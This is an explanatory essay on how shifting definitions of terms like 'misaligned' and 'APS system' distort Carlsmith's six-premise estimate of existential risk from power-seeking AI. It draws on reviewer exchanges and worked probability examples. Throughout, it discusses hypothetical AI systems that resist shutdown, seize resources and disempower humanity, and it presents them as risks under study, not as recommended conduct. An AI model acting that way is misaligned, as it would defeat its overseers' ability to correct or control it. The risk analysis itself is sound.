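# Definitional slippage across premises in multiplicative AI risk estimates

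## The six-premise estimate and its definitions

One way to estimate the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to humanity's future is to split the argument into premises, assign each a probability, and multiply the probabilities. The product is a valid estimate only if each term means the same thing in every premise. Definitional slippage occurs when someone uses one meaning of a word such as "misaligned" to judge one premise and a different meaning to judge another, then multiplies the results.

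Joseph Carlsmith made a six-premise estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he released in April 2021 while working at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy. He estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, a term he uses loosely for an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization. According to Forethought's profile page *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith, a philosopher, now works at the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy has become Coefficient Giving. He also wrote *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* for an Oxford University Press essay collection.

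The worry behind the report is that a capable system with a bad objective would have a reason to gain power and to resist people trying to take it back. Money, computing resources and influence are useful for almost any objective, and so is not being switched off.

### The premises and their product

The premises concern "APS systems", which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Each premise is conditional on all the earlier ones. The short labels in the table come from *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy's questionnaire for outside reviewers.

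| Premise | Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use are much harder to develop than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
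| 4. High-impact failures | Some APS systems in use do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than about $1 trillion of damage (2021 dollars). | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

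Carlsmith rounds this to about 5%. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as one involving systems that fall short of the APS definition. When he used low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith wrote that his overall probability had risen to above 10%. He gave the same figure in a March 2022 talk, recorded in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, and said he had become more worried about premises 2 to 5 in particular. He had not settled on new numbers for those premises, so the 2021 credences are his only complete set that multiplies out to a stated total.

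Carlsmith bases his credences on quite different kinds of reasons. The 65% on timelines draws on his own forecast of AI progress and on work by colleagues, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. The 80% on incentives comes mostly from his expectation that planning and strategic awareness will be useful for many tasks. He uses "incentives" in a slightly technical sense. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest tables are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. He admits that he gave little thought to the 95% for the last premise.

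### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A credence is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. Open Philanthropy explained this to reviewers using bets. Someone who thinks a claim is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on "1" than if the claim turns out to be true.

A conditional probability is the probability of a claim on the assumption that some other claim is true. The notation is P(B | A), which reads "the probability of B given A". Playing cards make the simplest example. The chance that the first card from a shuffled deck is an ace is 4 in 52. Given that it was an ace, three aces remain among 51 cards, so the chance that the next card is also an ace is 3 in 51. Multiplying gives the chance of drawing two aces in a row:

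P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 4/52 × 3/51 = 1/221, or about 0.45%

The chain rule extends this to any number of claims. For the six premises it reads:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The chain rule gives the exact probability that several claims are all true, even if they are not independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier claims. This follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. Independence is required only when the probabilities being multiplied are unconditional. But each claim that a factor assumes must be the same claim that an earlier factor measured. If a forecaster reads premise 3 one way when judging it and another way when assuming it for premise 4, the product can be too high or too low.

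Carlsmith's 65% on premise 4 is conditional on the assumptions to the right of the bar, which are that people can build APS systems, that they have strong incentives to do so, and that the dangerous ones are much easier to make. It is therefore not a forecast that AI systems will probably do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. He writes that granting the second and third assumptions raises the probability of serious failures a lot.

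An appendix to the report gives a second illustration. There Carlsmith restates the argument in three premises and leaves out the one about incentives. His credence in alignment difficulty, now conditional on timelines alone, drops from 40% to 35%. His explanation is that without strong incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to use. The two figures together imply a third that he does not state. Call x his credence in alignment difficulty if APS systems are feasible but strong incentives are absent. Then:

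0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x

so x is 0.15. Whether strong incentives exist moves the answer on alignment difficulty from 15% to 40%, and a reader who forgot to assume premise 2 before judging premise 3 would be answering a different question.

The three-premise version gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 4.6%, which Carlsmith again rounds to 5%. Strictly, this figure should not be lower than the six-premise one, since it covers the same catastrophes plus those that happen without strong incentives. The gap of half a percentage point is well within his rounding, but it gives a sense of how precise the estimates are.

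### APS systems and misaligned behavior

An APS system has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. It has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and business strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. A thermostat does not plan. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, does plan, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game.

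Misaligned behavior is behavior that the designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. Suppose a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it was wrong about whether a share price would rise. The designers did not intend the loss, but the behavior was not misaligned, because the system was trying to do what they wanted and failed through lack of competence. In his talk, Carlsmith compared this to an employee who gives a bad presentation, which is a failure of competence, whereas cleverly stealing the company's money is misalignment. He leaves "intended" somewhat vague, and assumes that lying, theft, harming people and resisting shutdown generally fall outside what designers intend.

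A system's behavior depends on its circumstances, so Carlsmith specifies which circumstances count. A system is fully aligned if it shows no misaligned behavior on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if it shows none on the inputs it will in fact receive. An "input" is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as text typed into a language model. Rewriting the system's internals does not count as an input. Carlsmith compares this to a soldier's loyalty, which need not survive arbitrary brain surgery.

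A system can be practically aligned without being fully aligned. Suppose a system would behave well in every situation except an asteroid strike, when its objectives would lead it to turn on its designers. It is not fully aligned, but it is practically aligned if no asteroid strikes. Practical alignment therefore depends on both the system and its surroundings. Designers can improve the system's objectives so that it behaves well across a broader range of inputs, or they can keep it away from the inputs on which it would misbehave.

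### Power-seeking and the least demanding standard

Plenty of misaligned behavior has nothing to do with existential risk. Carlsmith's example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply town A and town B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it, during certain storms, to send electricity only to town A. This behavior is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it is not an attempt to gain power. It would become one if the system hacked into extra computing resources to work out how to supply town A, or resisted when people tried to take the grid out of its control.

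Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behavior that consists of efforts to gain or keep power in unintended ways. Carlsmith shortens "power-seeking" to "PS" and adapts the two earlier definitions to it. A fully PS-aligned system shows no misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, while a practically PS-aligned system shows none on the inputs it will in fact receive.

Of these four standards, full alignment is the hardest to meet, and it guarantees the other three. Practical PS-alignment is the easiest, because any system that meets one of the other standards also meets this one. It guarantees none of the others. The grid controller could be practically PS-aligned while leaving town B in the dark every winter. Premise 3 uses practical PS-alignment, so a system has to do something fairly specific to fall short of it.

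Carlsmith connects ordinary misalignment to power-seeking through a hypothesis he calls instrumental convergence. In the report, the hypothesis is roughly that if an APS system is less than fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behavior involves strategic planning toward a bad objective, then by default we should expect it to be less than fully PS-aligned as well. Misbehavior on some inputs is thus a sign of power-seeking on some inputs, possibly different ones. In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith made the stronger claim that misaligned behavior on some inputs strongly suggests misaligned power-seeking "on those inputs too". A talk is looser than a written report, and one phrase shouldn't be given too much weight, but the difference bears directly on practical PS-alignment. The report's wording allows that a system that misbehaves in daily use might seek power only in situations that never arise,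 while the talk's wording implies that we should expect it to seek power in daily use.

### What the third premise compares

Under Premise 3, APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if people used them are much harder to develop than APS systems that would be practically PS-misaligned in use but are at least superficially attractive. The premise is easy to misread as a claim that misaligned AI systems will exist, but it only compares how hard the two kinds are to develop.

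Premise 3 compares how hard aligned and misaligned APS systems are to build, so it can be true in a world with no misaligned ones, either because every developer does the extra work to align them or because governments forbid the easier route. It can also be false in a world that contains dangerous systems, since a careless company might build a misaligned one even if the two kinds were about equally hard to develop. Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with aircraft: building a plane that flies is easier than building one that flies safely and reliably in many conditions. That difference in difficulty doesn't tell us how many unsafe planes are carrying passengers. Premise 4 is the first that requires misaligned systems to be in use and doing damage.

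Practical PS-alignment depends on the inputs a system will in fact receive, and a system that stays in the laboratory never receives inputs from the outside world. But premise 3 includes the words "if deployed", so judging it requires imagining how even those systems would behave in the outside world.

Even Carlsmith's own summaries sometimes simplify the comparison. When he previewed the argument in his talk, he described this step as the thought that it will be hard to get the systems' objectives right and to prevent power-seeking. He gave the full comparative version later, when he came to the numbers. A listener who remembered only the preview would estimate the probability that alignment is hard, without comparing that difficulty to another.

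### The review questionnaire

Open Philanthropy sought outside reviews of a draft of the report and gave each reviewer the same form. For each stage of the argument, it asked whether the reviewer found the discussion persuasive and for a rough probability of the premise, conditional on all the earlier ones. Near the end of the form, it listed Carlsmith's own six credences and asked for comments on them. It then asked for the reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises hold.

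The instructions described the premises as "imprecisely operationalized claims" and requested only a loose sense of the reviewer's views, on the grounds that even rough numbers are more useful than words like "plausible".

The form defined some terms more fully than others. It defined an APS system in the main text, next to the timelines question. A footnote defined misaligned behavior, misaligned power-seeking and practical PS-alignment in at most one sentence each, without the stock-trading and electrical-grid examples, and it did not define full alignment. The form gave the trillion-dollar figure beside "high-impact" and a short gloss for existential catastrophe, but no separate definition of "disempowerment". Reviewers could consult the whole report, but they would have had to go back to it, or remember it well, to keep the meanings of the terms fixed across six answers.

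Carlsmith then added replies to the completed forms, next to the passages they answered. The published reviews therefore often record how a reviewer understood a term, what Carlsmith had meant by it, and the probability the reviewer gave.

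## How a change of meaning between premises alters the product

When a reviewer and an author understand a term such as "misaligned" differently, one of them often has a less demanding sense in mind. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that, on common definitions, an AI system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would already be misaligned, and that nobody should be surprised if developers build systems with flaws that small. But he argues that misalignment gives a reason to expect human disempowerment only if the word means something much stronger, for instance that the system assigns far less disvalue to disempowering people than it should.

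A term's weak reading is its less demanding sense, and its strong reading is its more demanding one. Anything that satisfies the strong reading also satisfies the weak one. For example, a system that would readily disempower humanity must have some undesirable goal. If the reading changes between premises, the product is wrong by a predictable factor.

### The size and direction of the error

Suppose a town wants to know how likely its river is to flood next month. A forecaster splits this into the probability of a day of heavy rain and the probability of a flood if such a day occurs. "Heavy" could mean more than 20 mm in a day (the weak reading) or more than 50 mm (the strong reading). The river floods only if more than 50 mm falls in a day.

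The first premise has a weak reading, W, that some day next month brings more than 20 mm of rain, and a strong reading, S, that some day brings more than 50 mm. B is the event that the river floods. The assumed probabilities of W, S and B are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Out of 100 equally likely versions of next month, W is true in 60, S is true in 30 of those 60, and the river floods in 20 of those 30. The probability of a flood is therefore 20/60, or 1/3, given W, and 20/30, or 2/3, given S.

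| Reading used to judge the first premise | Reading assumed for the second | Product | In general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.6) | Weak (1/3) | 0.2 | P(B) |
| Strong (0.3) | Strong (2/3) | 0.2 | P(B) |
| Strong (0.3) | Weak (1/3) | 0.1 | r × P(B) |
| Weak (0.6) | Strong (2/3) | 0.4 | P(B) / r |

Either reading gives the right answer if the forecaster uses it for both factors. Moving from the weak reading to the strong one halves the first factor and doubles the second, so the product stays the same. If she switches readings between the factors, she gets half or twice the true probability.

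The last column uses the ratio r, the probability that the premise holds on its strong reading given that it holds on its weak reading. Because S implies W, r equals P(S) / P(W), which is 0.5 here. And because a flood requires S, and therefore W as well, P(B | W) is P(B) / P(W), while P(B | S) is P(B) / P(S). Substituting these into the two inconsistent products gives:

P(S) × P(B | W) = P(S) × P(B) / P(W) = r × P(B)

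P(W) × P(B | S) = P(W) × P(B) / P(S) = P(B) / r

Since r is at most 1, the first product is too low and the second is too high, unless r equals 1. The size of the error depends only on r, which can be close to 1 even when the two definitions look very different. If nearly every day with more than 20 mm of rain in this town also brought more than 50 mm, the forecaster could confuse the two thresholds and still get a roughly correct estimate.

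Sometimes neither meaning includes the other. "Heavy rain" might mean a single day above 50 mm in the first premise and a wet month overall in the second. If the flood requires a wet month, the product is off by a factor equal to the probability of a day above 50 mm divided by the probability of a wet month. That factor can be above or below 1, so nobody can tell whether the product is too high or too low without estimating both probabilities.

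### When the product contradicts itself

The forecaster who arrives at 0.4 can discover her mistake by comparing that figure with the probability of a day above 50 mm, which is 0.3. A flood requires such a day, and an event cannot be more probable than something it requires.

This check catches an overestimate only when P(B | S) is greater than r, as it is here (2/3 against 1/2). If the river flooded in only 10 of the 30 wettest months, the true probability would be 0.1 and the inflated product would be 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2. That is twice the right answer, but the check would miss it because it is below 0.3. The check also requires P(S), which this forecaster never had to estimate because her two factors were P(W) and P(B | S), so someone has to ask her for it separately.

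This check can't reveal an underestimate, because the true probability of a flood is no higher than the probability of anything a flood requires, and an underestimate is lower still. To catch one, the forecaster would need a lower bound, which is the probability of some event that guarantees a flood. If she believed that more than 100 mm of rain in a day would certainly flood the river, and gave such a day a probability of 0.15, she would see that 0.1 was too low.

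The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, gives an example of a forecast that falls below the lower bound implied by the forecaster's other estimates. Someone assigns 50% to going to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. The first number has to be higher unless the only possible war is one against both countries at once. But a multi-premise argument for catastrophe lists conditions the catastrophe requires rather than ways it could happen, so it gives upper bounds on the probability but no lower bounds. A forecaster who works only from the premises has some chance of noticing an overestimate but almost none of noticing an underestimate.

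### Events outside the strong reading

In the example so far, the river floods only after more than 50 mm of rain in a day. Suppose instead that 2 of the 20 flooded months have no such day, and the river floods in them because snow melts after a day with 30 mm of rain. The weak reading still gives 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2. On the strong reading, the river floods in 18 of the 30 months that have a day with more than 50 mm, so the product is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18.

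The forecaster who gets 0.18 uses her terms consistently. She has correctly estimated the probability that a month has both a day above 50 mm and a flood, but has left out floods that happen some other way. She can correct this by adding the missing 0.02. If she had changed a term's meaning between premises, she would have to re-estimate one of the factors, because there would be no missing scenario to add. In this version, the inconsistent products are 0.1 and 0.36. The second still fails the check above, although the upper limit is now 0.32, the probability of a day above 50 mm plus the 0.02 for other floods.

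Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises leave out some scenarios, and he describes figures based on them as lower bounds. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive to do so. The percentage point or two that he would add to his total corrects for these omissions but not for changes in meaning between premises. Calling the total a lower bound also assumes that the meanings stay consistent. Omitted scenarios can only make the total too low, but a change in meaning that inflates the total can push it above the true probability despite the omissions.

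### Several slips in one chain

A longer chain has more places where a meaning can change, and each change multiplies the product by its own factor. If two slips with r = 0.5 push the product in the same direction, it ends up at either a quarter of the right answer or four times it, so a true probability of 5% would come out as 1.25% or 20%. Three smaller slips with r = 0.8, all in the same direction, roughly halve or double the result. For a slip at a later premise, r has to be conditional on the earlier premises, like any other factor in the chain.

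Two slips in opposite directions can cancel, and they cancel exactly if one raises the product by the same ratio that the other lowers it. The product is then correct even though some of its factors are wrong. Those errors matter to anyone who uses the individual factors, for example to decide whether alignment research or emergency planning would reduce the risk more.

A slip occurs each time a word's meaning changes between premises, so there can be far fewer slips than premises that contain the word. A forecaster who judges premise 3 on a weak reading of "misaligned" and then assumes the strong reading for premises 4, 5 and 6 has slipped once. The same arithmetic applies if different people supply the factors.

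### A hypothetical slip in Carlsmith's estimate

A hypothetical case using Carlsmith's figures shows how much a moderate slip could matter. The value of r is invented, and the calculation is not evidence that he slipped. In this case, "misaligned" has a weak and a strong reading, r is 0.7 for premise 3, and the high-impact failures of premise 4 occur only if premise 3 holds on the strong reading. Premises 5 and 6 keep his credences.

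The strong reading of premise 3 implies the weak one, though this is not obvious because the premise compares how hard two kinds of system are to build. Suppose that systems free of serious misalignment are much harder to build than attractive systems with serious misalignment. Systems free of any misalignment are a subset of the first kind, so they are at least as hard to build. Attractive systems with some misalignment, serious or not, include the second kind, so they are no harder to build. The gap in difficulty is therefore at least as large on the weak reading.

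If Carlsmith had judged premise 3 on the weak reading and then assumed the strong one for premise 4, his total would be too high. The consistent answer would be 0.7 × 5.1%, or about 3.6%. He could reach it by lowering either premise 3 from 40% to 28% or premise 4 from 65% to about 46%.

If he had instead judged premise 3 on the strong reading and assumed only the weak one when estimating premise 4, his total would be too low. The consistent total would be 5.1% / 0.7, or about 7.3%, which he could reach by setting either premise 3 to about 57% or premise 4 to about 93%.

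The possible errors in the two cases are not equally large, although they look symmetrical at r = 0.7. In the second case, putting every premise on the strong reading means dividing the 65% for premise 4 by r. The result cannot exceed 100%, so r cannot be below 0.65 and the consistent answer cannot be above about 7.9%. The first case has no such limit, and the consistent answer falls toward zero as r gets smaller. With a credence as high as 65% on premise 4, a single change of meaning here could cause a large overestimate but only a moderate underestimate.

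Nobody would spot a slip with r = 0.7 from the size of the total. Carlsmith writes that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are salient, and both 3.6% and 7.3% are well inside that range. Repeating the exercise on different days might average out the variation in mood, but it would not remove a slip if he changed the meaning in the same place each time.

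### The fallacy of equivocation

Philosophers have long studied this mistake in arguments without probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines the fallacy of equivocation as an argument that exploits an ambiguous term by using it in one sense and then in another. In its example, the end of life is death, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. In the first premise, "end" means the point where life stops, and in the second it means the purpose of life.

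*On Equivocation* (Stoneham, 2003) argues that the fault in equivocation lies in the arguer's reasons, not in the logic. Someone might argue that bats are mammals and bats have handles, so some mammals have handles. She can insist that she means the flying animal both times, which makes her argument valid, but she has no reason to believe that flying animals have handles.

Other cases are harder to detect. Stoneham adapts an argument that socialism is mistaken because it presupposes equality, which individual differences make impossible. "Equality" could mean equal outcomes or equal treatment. Nobody can tell from the words alone whether the argument equivocates, because that depends on the speaker's reasons for each premise. On Stoneham's account, the speaker answers the charge by giving reasons for every premise on a single reading of the word.

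His account also applies well to probabilities. A forecaster can write down a definition, intend to use it throughout, and still slip, because the evidence behind one of her numbers concerns a different reading. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. This is good evidence that training can produce unintended goals, but Thorstad argues that no existing example comes close to the degree of misalignment that would lead a system to disempower humanity. A forecaster who raised her credence in premise 3 because of this experiment, and then pictured systems that aim to take over the world when she judged premise 4, would have changed what she meant by "misalignment" between the two premises, whatever definition she had written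 down.

A slip in meaning between factors differs from equivocation in two ways. An equivocal argument gives its conclusion no support, while a product with a slip in it may still be nearly right if r is close to 1. A slip can also make the product either too high or too low, whereas equivocation usually makes an argument look better than it is. People who equivocate usually take each premise in its most plausible sense. The inflated product fits this pattern because it pairs P(W), the larger version of the first factor, with P(B | S), the larger version of the second. The deflated product takes each premise in its less plausible sense, as might a critic who attacks the premises one at a time and looks for the most demanding reading of each.

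In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) claim that a different argument for AI risk relies on an equivocation about "intelligence." Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept the first premise if "intelligence" means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. They accept the second only if it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal.

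Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both premises. On the general meaning, they see nothing to stop a superintelligent system from reflecting on its goals and revising bad ones, as people sometimes do. On the instrumental meaning, they object that AlphaGo is already superhuman at finding good moves and threatens nobody. The AlphaGo example is not very strong, because one definition of instrumental intelligence they quote requires success in a wide range of environments, and AlphaGo succeeds in only one.

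Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the instrumental meaning is enough for both premises. He argues that a system built to maximize the number of paperclips could reflect on its goal, but would compare goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and so would almost always keep the one it has. He concedes that some issues remain unsettled if there are objective moral truths. Stoneham recommends this kind of defense, since it gives reasons for both premises on one reading. Whether it succeeds depends on how a superintelligent system would evaluate its goals, which a definition cannot settle.

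### Two errors with similar symptoms

A product can be too low even when definitions stay fixed, because forecasters may not fully take in the premises they are supposed to assume. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, includes this error in what he calls the Multiple-Stage Fallacy, in a post that jefftk quotes and answers. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged the later stages using his existing opinion of Trump, rather than the opinion he would have held after watching Trump get through the earlier ones.

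Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, would work. In reply, jefftk showed that his probabilities had been conditional all along, and gave an example of the updating Yudkowsky wanted. He had thought it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because a civilization able to run one would very probably have cheap, powerful computers. But he agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising events and reason as if one had seen them happen.

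In the flood example, insufficient updating can produce the same number as a slip. A forecaster might correctly assume a day with more than 50 mm of rain but raise the probability of a flood only from 0.2 to 1/3, when the right figure is 2/3. Her product is then 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.1. To tell which mistake she made, someone has to ask how much rain she was assuming. If she had 20 mm in mind, reminding her of the definition should correct the number. If she already had 50 mm in mind, the reminder won't help, and she needs to think harder about how that much rain affects the river. When each premise makes the next more likely, insufficient updating can only lower the product, so it cannot explain an inflated one.

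Relations between factors matter in other multiplicative models too. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) comments on a model in which several layers protect humanity from catastrophe. He argues that, for someone with no reason to favor one outcome over another, the relations between the layers make catastrophe more probable than it might first seem.

The other error comes from the number of stages. Yudkowsky observes that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any conclusion look improbable. A forecaster who never goes above 80% will arrive at no more than about 26% after six stages and 11% after ten, even if every claim is nearly certain and every term has a fixed meaning. Nate Soares, one of the report's reviewers, criticizes it on similar grounds.

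Carlsmith worried that the number of premises in his argument might bias his estimate, and he wrote the three-premise version partly to check for this. He doubted that the shorter version removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also warned that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

The two versions give 4.6% and 5.1%, which is at least mild evidence that the number of premises did not distort Carlsmith's total much, but hardly any evidence about a slip between premises 3 and 4. The short version merges the last three premises into one, so a meaning can no longer change among those three. But it still has a premise about how hard alignment is, followed by one about what misaligned systems will do, and "misaligned" could change its meaning between them just as easily. Carlsmith also restated the argument in positive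 terms, giving the probability at each step that things turn out well. He calculated these probabilities by subtracting each of his original credences from 100%, so any slip in the original would carry over unchanged.

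## Which AI systems the premises are about

Like "misaligned", the term "APS system" can change meaning along the chain. Premises 1 to 5 all concern APS systems, but a reader may picture one kind of system in the early premises and another in the later ones. The first two premises are that people will be able to build such systems and will have strong reasons to. The next three are that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones, and that some dangerous ones will seek power until humanity has none. If "planning" just means looking ahead before acting, the first two are easy to grant, since many useful programs already do that. The later premises depend on a more thorough kind of planning, in which a system recognizes that power would help it and acts on this.

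### What counts as planning

Carlsmith bases his idea of agentic planning on the kind of thinking a person does when working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. An AI system can qualify without thinking like a person, as long as it comes close enough that people can predict its behavior in the same way, by considering its objectives and what it expects its actions to achieve.

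The system need not maximize anything, its objectives can be short-term, and it can plan in some situations but not others. Carlsmith counts various self-driving cars as planners, as far as he understands them. He is unsure about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, because it might carry out elaborate strategies without representing their long-term consequences. Strategic awareness also comes in degrees. His rough test is whether the system could use its model of the world to answer, about as well as a human could, questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

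Carlsmith cares about planning and strategic awareness because he uses them to predict power-seeking, and he tried to define them so that the prediction would hold. He argues that if a system would be planning in pursuit of a bad objective in some situation, and its model of the world allows it to recognize that power would help, then by default we should expect it to seek power in that situation. But he warns that this may fail for loose versions of the concepts, and that people can "conflate weaker vs. stronger concepts at different points in one's reasoning".

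A system plans in the weak sense if it sometimes chooses actions by predicting their results, and in the strong sense if it does this consistently enough for the prediction about power to hold. Carlsmith intends the strong sense, which makes premise 2 harder to establish than it looks. His 80% has to be the probability of strong incentives to build systems that would recognize and respond to the usefulness of power, not just systems that sometimes predict the results of their actions.

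His main argument for premise 2 is that planning is useful. Running a company or a series of experiments seems to require a model of the world and a way of choosing actions that lead to good results. This is good evidence of demand for planning in the weak sense, but weaker evidence of demand for planning in the strong sense. Carlsmith himself is cautious about the argument. When he wrote, self-driving cars had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. If his 80% still rests on the weak sense while his later credences assume the strong sense, his total is too high. For instance, if incentives to build strong planners exist in only three-quarters (an invented figure) of the cases where incentives to build weak ones do, his 5.1% should be about 3.8%.

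The threshold for advanced capability creates a similar problem. Carlsmith deliberately set it low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, even collectively, and he advises readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities. A low threshold makes premise 1 more likely but should make premises 4 and 5 less likely. A reader who accepts 65% for premise 1 because the threshold is low, but then imagines a superintelligence when judging premise 5, will get a product that is too high.

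The meaning of "system" can also change. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with several programs. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another proposes plans, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. Together, the programs plan in pursuit of maximizing the company's earnings within the law, so the whole collection can be an APS system even though no single program has that objective.

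Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer who completed Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, questioned whether the report should treat such collections and single models together. The report's reasons for expecting bad objectives mostly concern how developers train individual models. If a network of thousands of models went wrong, the cause might be how people had connected them, and keeping humans involved might prevent the failure. Including such networks therefore makes premise 2 easier to accept, but the arguments for premise 3 apply less well to them. Carlsmith thought this point was important, but he suspected that much of the useful thinking would still happen inside the individual models, where the original problems would remain.

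### Soares's substitution

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares says he will use his own concept of AI systems worth worrying about instead of contorting his thinking to fit Carlsmith's. He means systems that can reason long and deeply enough to gain access to what he calls "the Scary Stuff", such as nanomachines that could kill everyone. These systems would also be more like an alien mind than an extension of a human's will, which excludes computer emulations of human brains. He warns that some of the apparent disagreement might come from this substitution.

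Soares described his concept as the broader one, and in some respects it is. He suspected that he considered agentic planning a much weaker condition than Carlsmith did. He thought any system able to design a machine for a specific real-world job must be focusing on questions about consequences, which already counts as planning in pursuit of an objective. He also thought strategic awareness mattered little. In his view, the systems likely to kill everyone would probably have it, but a system people used to end the danger from AI might well not.

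His concept is more demanding on capability, though, because a system could outperform the best human hackers without being able to wipe out humanity. So neither concept includes the other, and nobody can tell from the definitions alone which class of systems is more likely to exist by 2070.

Carlsmith replied to each of these differences. He was sympathetic to the broad view of planning, provided that the planning supports the prediction about power. He noted that a squirrel hides nuts for the winter but doesn't take other steps that might help it survive, and wondered whether a system could design nanotechnology in a similarly rigid way. Soares agreed that such a system would be the best way known to save the world, but did not expect anyone to build one.

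Carlsmith answered that the prediction depends on strategic awareness, since a system that can't recognize how power would help it has no reason to seek power. He accepted that a system without this awareness might help to end the danger, but that doesn't make the system itself worth worrying about. He also objected to a definition that excludes systems that are extensions of a human's will, because he wanted to leave open whether the systems would turn out to be aligned. Defining the systems as alien may settle part of premise 3 before anyone has estimated it.

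Soares guessed that Carlsmith might not count deeply deferential systems as planners. Carlsmith replied that a perfect butler is an APS system because it makes plans in pursuit of objectives, with strategic awareness. If developers learn to build perfect butlers, premise 3 therefore becomes less likely, but premise 2 does not. A forecaster who forgot this might lower both credences for the same reason and end up with too small a product.

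Soares first gave credences for the three-premise version of the argument. He assigned 85% to timelines, 95% to alignment difficulty, and 95% to misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's figures for the same premises were 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares then made quick estimates for the six-premise version.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
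| 1. Timelines | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% |

Soares attributed the drop from 77% to 69% to the number of stages, the same bias Yudkowsky describes. He thought he had not fully corrected for it, and that his real probability was higher than the products of his stage probabilities.

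That explains only about half of the drop. The other half comes from splitting the final premise, which replaced one factor of 95% with two. Soares was certain of premise 2, so assuming it should not have changed his credence in alignment difficulty, but that credence fell from 95% to 90%. He chose his numbers "off the cuff" and to the nearest 5%, so this inconsistency may not mean much.

Despite the change of concept, his product is still a coherent estimate of the probability of catastrophe from the systems he worries about, if he had those systems in mind throughout. His comments mostly fit this reading. His arguments about timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Carlsmith said he would be open to betting against the 85% if it referred to a demanding version, such as a single system that could easily kill everyone with nanotechnology.

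But his individual credences are not comparable with Carlsmith's, because they are probabilities of different claims. Two forecasters could both assign 80% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, 60% to a more powerful kind becoming feasible, and 30% to a catastrophe, which would require the more powerful kind. If the first builds her estimate around APS systems, she gets 80% × 37.5%. If the second builds his around the more powerful kind, he gets 60% × 50%. Both products are 30%, but anyone comparing the factors would wrongly conclude that the forecasters disagree about timelines and about danger.

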